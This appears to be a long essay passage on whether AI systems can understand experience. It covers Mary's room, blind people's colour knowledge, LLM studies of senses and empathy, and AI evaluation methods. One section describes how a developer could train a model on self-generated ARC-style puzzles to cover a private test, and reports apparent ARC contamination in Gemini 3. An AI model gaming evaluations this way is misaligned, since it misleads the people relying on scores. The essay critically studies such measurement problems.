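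Bourget (2021), in the draft book *Grasping*, responds to the evidence of unconscious competence by arguing that much human thinking uses "empty" thoughts, which people manipulate without grasping them. This kind of thinking can be unconscious, but he holds that people can reason robustly about a claim only in consciousness, which he calls "the CPU of the mind". The sugar factory results fit this account quite well, because what the volunteers learned but could not explain did not extend far beyond the situations they had practised.

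Even so, a fact about human brains need not hold for other systems. On 1 December 2026, Fleming wrote of the "staggering advances in mathematics" that AI had made in the previous few weeks. New proofs require reasoning about claims that nobody has settled before, and such reasoning is robust by any ordinary standard. Either the systems that found these proofs have experiences, or robust reasoning is possible without them. Bourget's account of how people reason could be true in both cases, but in the second it would not apply to machines.

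## Understanding colour, pain and grief without having felt them

A migraine is a harder case for the functional criterion than a mathematical proof, because part of understanding a migraine is knowing how it feels. McSweeney says that when she has a migraine coming on, she has a good grasp of the fact that she has one, because she knows what that is like. But she says she has almost no understanding of why she has it, which would take a lot of anatomy and neuroscience. A neurologist who has never had a headache may understand the causes of a migraine well but have little grasp of what having one is like.

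Chen and colleagues allow for both people in their framework. They treat subjective experience as an optional requirement that one can add to any account of understanding, and they note that the relevant notion of understanding may depend on its object. Somebody could therefore require experience for understanding what migraines are like, but not for understanding what causes them. It is less obvious what a being without the experience would lack, apart from the experience itself.

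### What Mary learns when she sees red

Frank Jackson invented Mary, a scientist confined to a black-and-white room, to refute physicalism. He argued that if she knows every physical fact about colour vision and still learns something when she sees a ripe tomato, some facts are not physical. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the story may still be a problem for the functional criterion. Before her release, Mary could predict how any person's brain would respond to a tomato and what that person would say about it. If she still had something to learn about seeing red, her understanding was incomplete despite her ability to make these predictions.

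The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby, who was born without any colour vision, came close to being a real Mary. He wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour could not help him understand "the true nature of colours".

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied to Jackson that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact, like someone who learns to ride a bicycle. Lewis listed the abilities to recognise red, to remember seeing it and to imagine it. This reply suits the functional criterion because it treats the gap in Mary's understanding as a gap in what she can do. A machine with a camera can already recognise red. Imagining red is a harder case, because a person who imagines it has an experience somewhat like seeing it. A machine without experience could at most do the tasks that imagining helps people do, such as warning that a red rug would clash with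 an orange sofa.

Michael Tye objected that people can know what an experience is like without having Lewis's abilities. Someone choosing paint can see exactly how one shade of red on the card looks and an hour later be unable to remember it, imagine it or pick it out from its neighbours. A defender of Lewis could reply that while she was looking, she had a different ability, that of telling the shades apart. But a colour meter can do that too, and few people would say it knows what red looks like.

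Other physicalists, including Brian Loar, hold that Mary comes to represent an old fact in a new way. A traveller might know that the last train leaves at 11.40, then look at the clock and realise that it is leaving *now*. The timetable hasn't changed, but he now thinks of the departure in a way that makes him run. Mary already knew about the brain state that people are in when they see red, and she can now think of it as *this* experience. On Loar's view, nobody can think of it that way without having had the experience. If he is right, a machine that felt nothing could state every fact about seeing red and still lack one way of thinking about it.

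Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. In his version, somebody tries to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She isn't fooled, because she knows what each colour does to her nervous system and can tell from her own reactions which one she is seeing. Dennett thinks the original story persuades people because they imagine Mary knowing a great deal, when she is supposed to know everything. His version makes it plausible that she could name the colour. But she has to look at the banana and notice how she reacts, so it doesn't show that she knew beforehand what blue would be like.

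Jackson later gave up the argument and became a physicalist. Lewis and Loar may well have defended physicalism successfully, but both accept that Mary lacks something until she sees red. Only Dennett's reply would let the functional criterion cover colour experience without exception.

### The children, the chemists and the angels

Critics of chatbots often argue that a chatbot is in Mary's position with everything it writes about, including water. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered them in *Meaningful*, a short dialogue on his blog Slate Star Codex. Two children read a sentence by an AI about boys who splash each other until they are soaked. One child says the AI understands what water is. The other says it understands only relationships between words, and has no concept of what water looks like or how it feels to be wet.

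Two chemists overhear them, and one remarks that the children don't understand water either, because neither knows that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen. The other protests that the child knows what water looks like and how it tastes. The first replies that those are only relationships between pieces of sense-data. The child has learned that a clear, shiny appearance goes with a cold, wet feeling, and "water" is her label for the combination. The chemists then admit that there may be levels below chemistry they know nothing about, and two angels who are listening make the same complaint about them.

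In a comment below the dialogue, Alexander explained that he sees language, sense-data and chemistry as separate systems of knowledge whose structures match in certain ways. In his view, a person can understand each system on its own terms and can also understand how one maps onto another. He objects to people who claim that they understand the real thing while everyone else is shuffling symbols.

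One reader replied that GPT-2, the AI of the time, lacked something more ordinary. A person who reads a book about arithmetic uses it as instructions for adding numbers, whereas GPT-2 used it as a sample of English to imitate. The objection correctly identified an ability GPT-2 lacked, but current chatbots routinely carry out procedures they have only read about.

Alexander's argument works well for water. The chemist can claim to understand water better than the child because the child's sensations are signs of a liquid whose structure she can't see. But the feeling of being wet has no hidden structure of that kind. If we want to understand that feeling, the child isn't missing a deeper level, and a chemist who had never been wet would know less about it than the child does. The dialogue therefore defeats the claim that a system with access only to relationships understands nothing about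 water, but it doesn't show that Mary understands what it is like to see colour.

### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke told of a blind man who thought hard about what scarlet was and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that no explanation could give such a person the idea of a colour. People who have never seen are the closest experimenters can get to Mary, and psychologists have now tested in some detail what they know.

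Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. These frequencies correlated strongly between the groups for shape (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and texture (0.77), but weakly for colour (0.35). Sighted people made a white pile with the polar bear, the sheep and the swan, and a pink one with the pig and the flamingo. The blind group's sortings showed no such piles.

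What blind people know about colour, texture and shape does not seem to come mainly from sighted people's descriptions. Kim and colleagues measured how easily sighted people put each feature into words, using an index that rises when people use fewer words and agree on them more. Colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. If blind people had learned mainly from descriptions, they should have known more about colour than about the other features, but they knew least about it.

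The blind participants seem instead to have worked out what animals look like from what kind of animals they are. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. They treated bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. This method fails for colour, because knowing that a pig is a mammal and a flamingo is a bird doesn't suggest that both are pink. The blind group's colour piles followed evolutionary relationships to some extent, with a correlation of 0.21, while the sighted group's piles showed almost no correlation.

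The blind and sighted participants also differed on other features. When they ordered animals by size, the average order was nearly the same in both groups. But blind individuals' orders agreed with a reference ranking from a second sighted group of 35 people only 50 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for sighted individuals.

Blind people do much better on the general principles that colours follow than on arbitrary facts, such as that marigolds are yellow. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), later work by Marina Bedny's group found that people born blind, like sighted people, understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. The science writer Emma Barratt reports that the blind participants made similar inferences about completely new objects from the objects' category alone. These results are nearly the reverse of what Locke expected, which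 was that a blind person would pick up arbitrary facts without understanding colour.

Language can also carry associations that seem to come from looking. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. People with red-green colour blindness link colours to emotions in much the same way as everyone else, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*.

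But people who have such knowledge may not use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. A sighted shopper sees a lemon's colour whether or not she needs to, while someone born blind knows it as one fact among many and rarely has a use for it.

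### Passing as colour-sighted

In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a person can understand a practice by talking at length with those who do it, without ever doing it herself. They call this *interactional expertise*. They think someone could learn through conversation to say everything about cycling that a cyclist can, though not to ride a bicycle. Their boldest claim, the "strong interactional hypothesis", is that such people, at their most fluent, are indistinguishable from practitioners in any test that uses language alone.

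They developed the idea partly in answer to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who held that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. Collins imagined a lion cub that could learn to talk and grew up among people. It would learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though a lion's knees aren't suited to sitting on one. A group of lions would never have invented the word. On this view, someone in the community must have the right body and experiences, but not every speaker needs them.

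To test this, Collins, Evans and their colleagues used the imitation game. A judge with normal colour vision questioned two hidden people, one with normal colour vision and one who was colour-blind and pretending not to be. The judges couldn't tell which was which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's explanation, that colour-blind people have been immersed in the language of colour perceivers "all their lives". People with normal colour vision haven't been immersed in the talk of colour-blind people, and colour-blind judges could usually spot them when they pretended to be colour-blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise* describes the general result that whether people can pass as members of a group depends on how well immersed they are in its language.

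Most colour-blind people can see some colours, so experience contributed to their success. Collins and Evans therefore repeated the game with people who had been blind from a very early age. They didn't really believe their own hypothesis and wanted to find where it failed, but to their surprise it held for this group too.

Passing the game does not show that a pretender fully equals the people he imitates, because a judge may not think of the question that would expose him. The rules can also protect him. After nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins passed as one, but the organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to hide his style. The game also tests only what people say, and a colour-blind man who talks perfectly about strawberries may still pick unripe ones.

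Collins doesn't think that any of this helps computers. He agrees that they could do without a human body, but thinks they can't be intelligent because they can't join a society and learn its language as a member. A language model learns instead from the written record of other people's conversations. Still, the strong hypothesis proposes a test in language, and it would be hard to exclude a model that passed just because it had learned differently. Collins and Evans also suspect that interactional expertise is parasitic, and would decay without regular contact with practitioners. If so, a model's command of colour words depends on people who can see, as a blind person's does.

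### Language models on the senses and the emotions

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues tested whether text alone conveys the structure of the senses. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of sensations are. The six modalities were colour, taste and four aspects of hearing: pitch, loudness, timbre and the sounds of consonants. The models received only text, such as a frequency in hertz or a web colour code. Their ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. When the researchers turned the ratings into maps, with similar items close together, the colours formed the familiar wheel and the pitches formed a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie near each other.

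Part of this may be easier than it sounds. A web code lists a colour's amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could estimate some of the similarities by comparing the numbers. Even an accurate similarity map also doesn't show how each colour looks to someone. If every hue on the colour wheel swapped places with its opposite, each would keep the same neighbours, so a being that experienced green where other people experience red could give the same ratings. Real colour experience may be too asymmetrical for a perfect swap, but the ratings still describe only how colours relate to one another, and Mary could have produced them without leaving her room.

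Qihui Xu and colleagues found a clearer weakness in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by two OpenAI models and two Google models. The models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as how emotionally arousing a word is. They were further off on the senses, such as how much one experiences a thing by smell, and furthest off on action, such as how much one experiences a thing by using the legs and feet. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on questions related to vision.

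These are failures to predict what people will say, so a defender of the functional criterion can count them as gaps in understanding without mentioning experience. The benefit of images suggests that the models lacked information, but Marjieh and colleagues found that training on images gave GPT-4 no special advantage with colours. Both results can be true if text covers some sensory matters much better than others. Books and websites are full of colour wheels, but people seldom write that climbing stairs involves the legs. All these models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

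Language models seem to do better with emotions. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In one question, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it, and the test-taker must choose Michael's most effective response. The best answer is to talk to his superior rather than argue with the colleague, resent him in silence or steal an idea back. The models averaged 81 per cent, while people had averaged 56 per cent when the tests' designers first tried them out. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals when the researchers gave both to people.

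The new versions of the test make it unlikely that the models had just memorised the answers. But somebody who knows how people usually feel and what calms them down can do well on such a test without sharing the feelings. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model understands anger in the way a wise but detached adviser might.

### Pain and grief from the outside

The few people born unable to feel pain provide a better test of whether an adviser needs to have had the feeling. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve of them in 2006. The twelve judged how much pain other people's faces expressed about as well as anyone else, and their ratings of painful situations described in words were no different from other people's. But they gave lower ratings than other people did to videos of painful events in which the victim's face and voice showed no sign of pain.

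The patients' low ratings of the videos suggest that experience helps. People who have felt pain can draw on their memories of it when they see an injury, which the patients couldn't do. But the patients had learned how much the situations described in words would hurt, presumably from what other people said and did, and more information might also correct their ratings of the videos. A language model has read far more accounts of burns and broken bones than any of these patients, and a researcher could check its estimates of pain against victims' own ratings.

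Some people make a stronger claim about grief, that understanding a bereaved person means reliving the loss with her. The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo gave probably the most powerful example in *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage*, first published in 1984. He and his wife, Michelle Rosaldo, had lived among the Ilongot of the northern Philippines, where older men told him that the rage they felt in grief had driven them to cut off people's heads. Rosaldo found this too simple and looked for a deeper explanation, such as the idea that one death cancels another. In 1981 Michelle fell to her death during fieldwork. Rosaldo felt rage as well as sorrow, and realised that the men had meant exactly what they said.

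His loss improved his understanding by a standard that a functionalist accepts, because it led him to replace a wrong explanation with a better one. But the Ilongot men had already told him the better one. A colleague who believed them could have reached it without losing anybody, and then predicted which deaths would lead to violence. She still wouldn't have known how the rage felt. McSweeney allows for this kind of difference between what someone can grasp by living through an event and by observing it.

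Reliving a loss can also mislead. Rosaldo cautioned that his own anger was not the same as the Ilongot men's, but a widower may assume that a widow feels as he did, even if she is mostly relieved. To find out, he has to listen to what she says and see how she behaves, as an observer would. Having grieved gives him something to compare with her grief, and perhaps more patience, but it doesn't guarantee that he has understood her.

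### Sympathy with an AI label

Most people who confide in someone want more than an accurate description of their feelings. Psychologists commonly divide empathy into understanding what another person feels, feeling it with them, and caring about them. Several experiments have tested how people respond to support from a chatbot, and their results are easy to misread if one confuses these three.

In a 2024 study, Yidan Yin and colleagues asked people to describe a difficult situation they were facing. Each person received a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person, and the researchers told some people the true source and others the wrong one. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and Bing Chat was also better at detecting which emotions they felt. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

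In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote the replies, and the researchers labelled some as human and some as AI. People rated the replies with the human label as more empathic and more supportive, and felt better after reading them. Ratings fell even when people only suspected that the human had used AI for help. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. When people wanted somebody to feel with them or care about them, they tended to choose a human over an AI.

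These results can't show that the AI misunderstood anybody, because the replies labelled as human also came from an AI, and whatever understanding went into them was the same. The label changed readers' beliefs about who wrote the replies, and it did most harm where the replies claimed a feeling. "You must be dreading the first Christmas without him" is equally perceptive whoever wrote it, but "My heart aches for you" is untrue if the writer feels nothing. Readers seem to find fellow feeling missing from replies they believe an AI wrote, or at least to doubt that it is there.

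Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, had already argued in 2023 that human empathy is valuable partly because a friend has limited time and emotional energy and chooses to give some of it to us. That would be a reason to prefer a clumsy friend to a perceptive chatbot, and people do seem to have such a preference. Joshua Wenger and colleagues found that people chose to receive empathy from a human more often than from an AI, although they rated the AI's empathy higher.

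How much the AI label lowers ratings also depends on whether the reader is the person being comforted. In another study from 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed people replies to strangers' accounts of their troubles. Readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies were the AI's. The comfort was meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to mind whether the writer had felt anything.

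## How understanding is tested in AI systems

A model that averages 81 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence may have worked out the answers, but the score alone does not show that it did. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans failed when nobody in sight knew the answer. Questioners leaned forward slightly while he tapped and straightened up at the right number, which was his cue to stop. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, treats the horse as a cautionary tale in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Hans could read people's posture, but his audience thought they were testing his arithmetic.

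### What else can produce a good score

Other than understanding, the simplest explanation for a high score is memorization. If a test and its answers are on the web, they may have been in the model's training data, and the model may only be repeating them. Researchers can guard against this by writing new questions or keeping the test private.

A model can answer new questions correctly by using shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to go with the right answers in one test. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of BERT, an early language model that did nearly as well as people at picking the statement that completes an argument. It had learned that certain words, such as "not", were more common in the right options. After researchers rewrote the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

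A developer can also train a model for a test without seeing any of its questions. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation keeps the official test private. But the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost every puzzle in the private test resembles one the model has trained on.

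The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC puzzles. But the public puzzles would have been enough to teach it the code, so the test doesn't show that anyone generated millions more.

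Chen and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A student who works through every past exam may learn the subject as well as how to pass the exam, but her mark becomes weaker evidence of how she would do on questions unlike those in past exams.

### New versions of old puzzles

One way to detect memorising is to write new questions about the same ideas and see how far scores fall. In 2023, Mitchell and her colleagues published ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC puzzles with ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles about these concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. They tested eight reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models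 averaged 54.39 per cent on the old puzzles and 31.18 per cent on the new ones.

Some of that fall may come from memorising, since the old puzzles had been public for three years. But the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the solver usually has to draw the total as stripes across the original grid, while the old ones required a separate row of bars. The fall in the average doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

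The study's other measurement is more informative. Each new puzzle came with ten test grids instead of the usual few, all following the same rule. A solver that either found the rule or missed it would tend to get all ten grids right or all ten wrong. The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48 per cent of the grids. It solved all ten in only 23.17 per cent of the puzzles and at least one in 93.21 per cent, so it got some right and some wrong in about 70 per cent of the puzzles. It may have found rules that work for only some grids, or it may have found the right rule and made slips, since a grid with one wrong square counts as wrong. A single correct grid was therefore poor evidence that the model could apply the rule to the next one. The strongest commercial models might do much better, but Mondorf and colleagues left them out so that others could repeat the work.

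A small network with about 18 million parameters was also trained, only on the worked examples in these puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it solved 17.59 per cent of the test grids. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4 per cent, more than any of the large models, and got all ten grids right in 58.3 per cent of the puzzles. Anyone who saw only the final scores would have ranked it first, but it had practised every rule in the test and had no information about anything else.

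### Definitions that a model cannot apply

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) examines why people trust exams. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but people's misunderstandings are few and systematic, so a few questions are enough to reveal them. For example, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will give the wrong definition, write haikus with an extra syllable and reject correct ones. If she gives the right definition, we can be fairly sure that she will also write and recognize haikus correctly.

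The argument can be made exact. Call a way of understanding a concept an interpretation, *f*. It assigns 1 or 0 to every statement or example that bears on the concept, according to whether it counts as correct. Let *f*\* be the right interpretation, and let H be the set of all the interpretations that people actually have. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of questions, S, such that

if *f* is in H and *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f*\*.

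No person can answer all the keystone questions about a concept correctly and still misunderstand it. But this guarantee covers only interpretations that people might have. A language model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, answering every keystone question correctly but getting other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They say that human exams are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. But it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack.

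"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes a test for potemkins, cases where a model can explain a concept but can't use it. Seven models were asked to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example that met given conditions and editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

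The models' failure rate for classifying examples was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to get this scale, because guessing gets half of such yes-or-no questions right, so the models were right about 72 per cent of the time.

A second test checked models' consistency by having each one write an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04. In a third test, models answered standard exam questions, wrote related questions, answered those and marked their own answers. The average failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because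 if a model marks its own answer as wrong, either the answer or the marking shows a misunderstanding.

That reasoning seems too strict to me. A teacher who marks a hundred scripts will make a few mistakes, and nobody concludes that she misunderstands the subject. The two automatic tests also rank the models very differently, so they can't both be good measures of one underlying incoherence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the least consistent of the nine models tested, but had two of the three lowest failure rates when marking their own answers. o3-mini was the most consistent, yet its failure rate in marking was 0.66.

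The weakest part of the argument is its premise that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Students often recite a definition that they can't apply, and in Berry and Broadbent's simulated sugar factory, verbal instruction improved people's answers to questions about the task without improving their control of the factory. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and it predicted later success only slightly better. But they judged whether the tasks were too hard for people by looking at examples of the models' mistakes. Giving the whole test to people who could define the concepts would have shown how often they failed to apply them.

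The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates are out of date. The low inconsistency of the two reasoning models suggests that at least one kind of potemkin was already becoming rarer. Whatever the rates, a pass mark in a human exam supports the same conclusion about a model as about a person only if we have some reason to think that the model can't fail in ways the exam wasn't designed to catch. This is an objection to using too few kinds of question to test for the abilities that the functional criterion requires. It isn't an objection to the criterion itself, since a system that can't write an ABAB verse lacks one of those abilities.

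### Checking the rule as well as the answer

Teachers ask pupils to show their working because a right answer can come from a wrong method. For the same reason, Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models from 2025 to fill in the grids of ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule they had used. In one puzzle the solver has to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the numbers were only codes for colours, and the rule would have failed with a different code.

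OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers, while people who saw them as pictures solved 73 per cent. Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules given with the answers by hand, taking the models' rules from runs in which they could also write and run code. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent of people's.

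The true gap may be smaller than the difference between the two percentages, because roughly 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too vague to classify. If all of these had been shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26 per cent. People also could not exploit the number codes, because they never saw them. And a stated rule is only evidence of how a model reached its answer, although the grid did follow from the rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

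When the models received pictures instead of numbers, their accuracy understated what they had grasped rather than overstating it. Even with code to help it, o3 solved only 29.2 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 5.8 per cent and stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could work out the rule and still fill in the grid wrongly.

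### What, why and what if

All these tests concern puzzles or single concepts. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whole scientific phenomena. De Regt, a co-author, views understanding as a skill, and the paper applies this view to both people and machines. The test has three levels, consisting of *what*, *why* and *what-if* questions. A *what* question requires information, such as the charge of the electron. A *why* question requires an explanation, preferably one that nobody can look up, such as why only one of two patients got better with the same treatment.

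One of their examples is a weight bouncing on a spring. The time for one bounce is

T = 2π√(m/k),

where m is the mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. If somebody asks what would happen with a spring four times as stiff, the formula gives the answer directly, because T halves. Barman and colleagues also suggest asking what would happen if the spring broke. Nothing in the formula covers that. The person has to realise that the weight would stop bouncing and fall, so the question tests whether she can tell when her explanation no longer applies.

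They suggest grading understanding by the number of correct answers, with some questions weighted more than others. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the web. They report no scores for this proposed test. They justify the three levels by saying that somebody who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why questions, but that the reverse doesn't hold. That seems right for people but not for every machine. The EQUATION program can calculate how far an object would fall on the moon but can't answer any why questions, so a machine's results at one level shouldn't be used to infer its results at another.

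Barman and colleagues also improve on an earlier proposal, in which an AI teaches a theory to a student and a referee tries to tell their explanations apart. The AI would pass that test if it and the student were equally confused, because the referee couldn't distinguish them. Barman and colleagues would instead test the student before and after the lessons, with different questions, and test the AI separately so that a brilliant teacher doesn't fail because of a poor student.

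### When a wrong answer misleads

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who copies from her neighbour can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers readily doubt that a model's successes show competence, but often treat its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. They call this treatment of failures *auxiliary oversight* because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are obstacles unrelated to the capacity being tested.

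The wording of a question can keep a model from showing what it understands. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models follow English grammar. They asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, and they also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models did worse when asked directly. Judging grammar explicitly is an additional skill, which many fluent speakers lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for false-belief tests, which ask where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away. A model that has completed only its first stage of training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

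Comparing AI systems with people can also be unfair if they are tested under different conditions. In one experiment on sentences with nested clauses, people outperformed language models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Limiting how much computation a model can do can also make the comparison unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before answering. It was asked what was too big when someone needed larger jars for his glow sticks. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

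When a model fails a test, people often disagree about whether the obstacle is separate from the capacity being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model matched people on letter puzzles, such as what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABD. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models the same puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. The models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar list, which those models did badly unless they could run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

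Defenders of a model might explain away every failure in this way. The best protection is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again, as Lampinen did. If the model still fails when it has examples, time and a tool for counting, the lack of them doesn't explain the failure. It also helps to consider how well people do. ConceptARC's puzzles were meant to be easy for people, who still got more than a quarter of them wrong on the first attempt.

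Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is the assumption that a method unlike ours can't be real competence. This bias could affect how we judge o3's rules. An "unintended" rule is only one that the puzzle's designers didn't have in mind. Claude's rule about the second-smallest number is flawed because it would fail if somebody changed the colour codes. A strange rule that kept working under such changes would deserve full credit.

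### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the third version of its test in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has a handful of possible moves, but isn't told the rules or the goal. A program making a million random moves must not be able to get past any level after the first. To keep the games different, the designers also check whether one short program could solve two of them. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time, so trying everything scores poorly even if it eventually works.

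People could solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Because of the way the test counts moves, the models may have made some progress despite these scores, but they were nowhere near as efficient as people at working out an unfamiliar game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper's general explanation is that models reason well only in fields that their training has covered, whereas human reasoning has no such limit.

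On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. From the medium effort setting upwards, more effort made little difference with the adapter, where every score was above 98 per cent, while scores in the standard harness ranged from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent.

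As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves work the model has already done and supplies nothing about the games, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is too sceptical. A person playing the same game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and we would expect her to do worse too if she had to rely on written notes after every move. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the standard harness tests note-taking as well as working out the game. The lower score is still useful to anyone who plans to run the model without the adapter.

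Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. These notes partly show how the model reached its moves, which is the kind of evidence Beger and colleagues looked for. They impressed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models who had argued for years that AI systems need symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he also wrote that the key question was how robust the ability was, that nobody yet knew the answer, and that success on the test did not prove general intelligence.

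In November, the updated GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. It did so only with a provider adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. Users were reporting faults in the same model at the time, as TecStudio's title indicates. The score is compatible with these faults because the test deliberately excludes language and general knowledge, and most of what people ask of a chatbot involves both.

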